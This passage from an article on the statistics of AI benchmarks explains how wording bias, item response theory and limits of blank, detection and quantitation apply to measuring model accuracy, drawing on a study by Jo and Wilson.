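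Their own example deals with sensitivity to wording. For each question, they assume:

observed result = true accuracy + effect of the wording + random error

If a benchmark has only one wording of each question, a tester can't separate the first two terms. A true accuracy of 60% with a wording that lowers the score by 10 points would give the same results as a true accuracy of 50% with a neutral wording. Jo and Wilson therefore tested many rewordings of each question, assuming that their effects average out to zero. They tried seven small open models on eight tasks. In 38 of the 56 combinations, the original wording biased the score, by as much as 15 points in either direction. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the bias was at most 8 points.

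The theory also determines what the tester is estimating. Jo and Wilson estimated both average accuracy and latent ability, which item response theory defines only relative to an assumed distribution of abilities. They could estimate latent ability with similar precision using only 4% to 27% of the questions, but the estimate will be wrong if the theory's formula doesn't fit how models behave.

On this view, the LoB still applies almost unchanged, because it is a limit on observed scores and doesn't require a scale of ability. The tester only has to argue that the blank lacks the ability and run it with the same variety of wordings as the system under test.

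The LoD applies to a success rate on a stated population of items, wordings and settings. On 198 four-option items, the LoD is 36%, which requires a system to know about 15% of the answers. If the benchmark's wording lowers the system's score by 8 points, the system must average 44% across rewordings for the test to detect its success reliably, which requires knowing about 25% of the answers. These figures describe success on that kind of question. To turn them into an LoD for scientific ability, a tester would need a theory connecting that success to scientific ability, and a way to test the theory on systems known to have only a little of the ability.

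The LoQ needs the most theory, because a goal for bias requires a true value to compare the score with. Under Jo and Wilson's theory, the tester can estimate one source of bias by comparing the score on the original wording with the average score over rewordings. But rewording can't show how far accuracy on a set of mathematics problems is from mathematical ability in general, a question Jo and Wilson leave open. The goal for imprecision depends on the scale. A maximum CV makes sense for a success rate, which has a floor of zero. For a latent ability, the tester should instead set a maximum standard error in the units of the ability scale.
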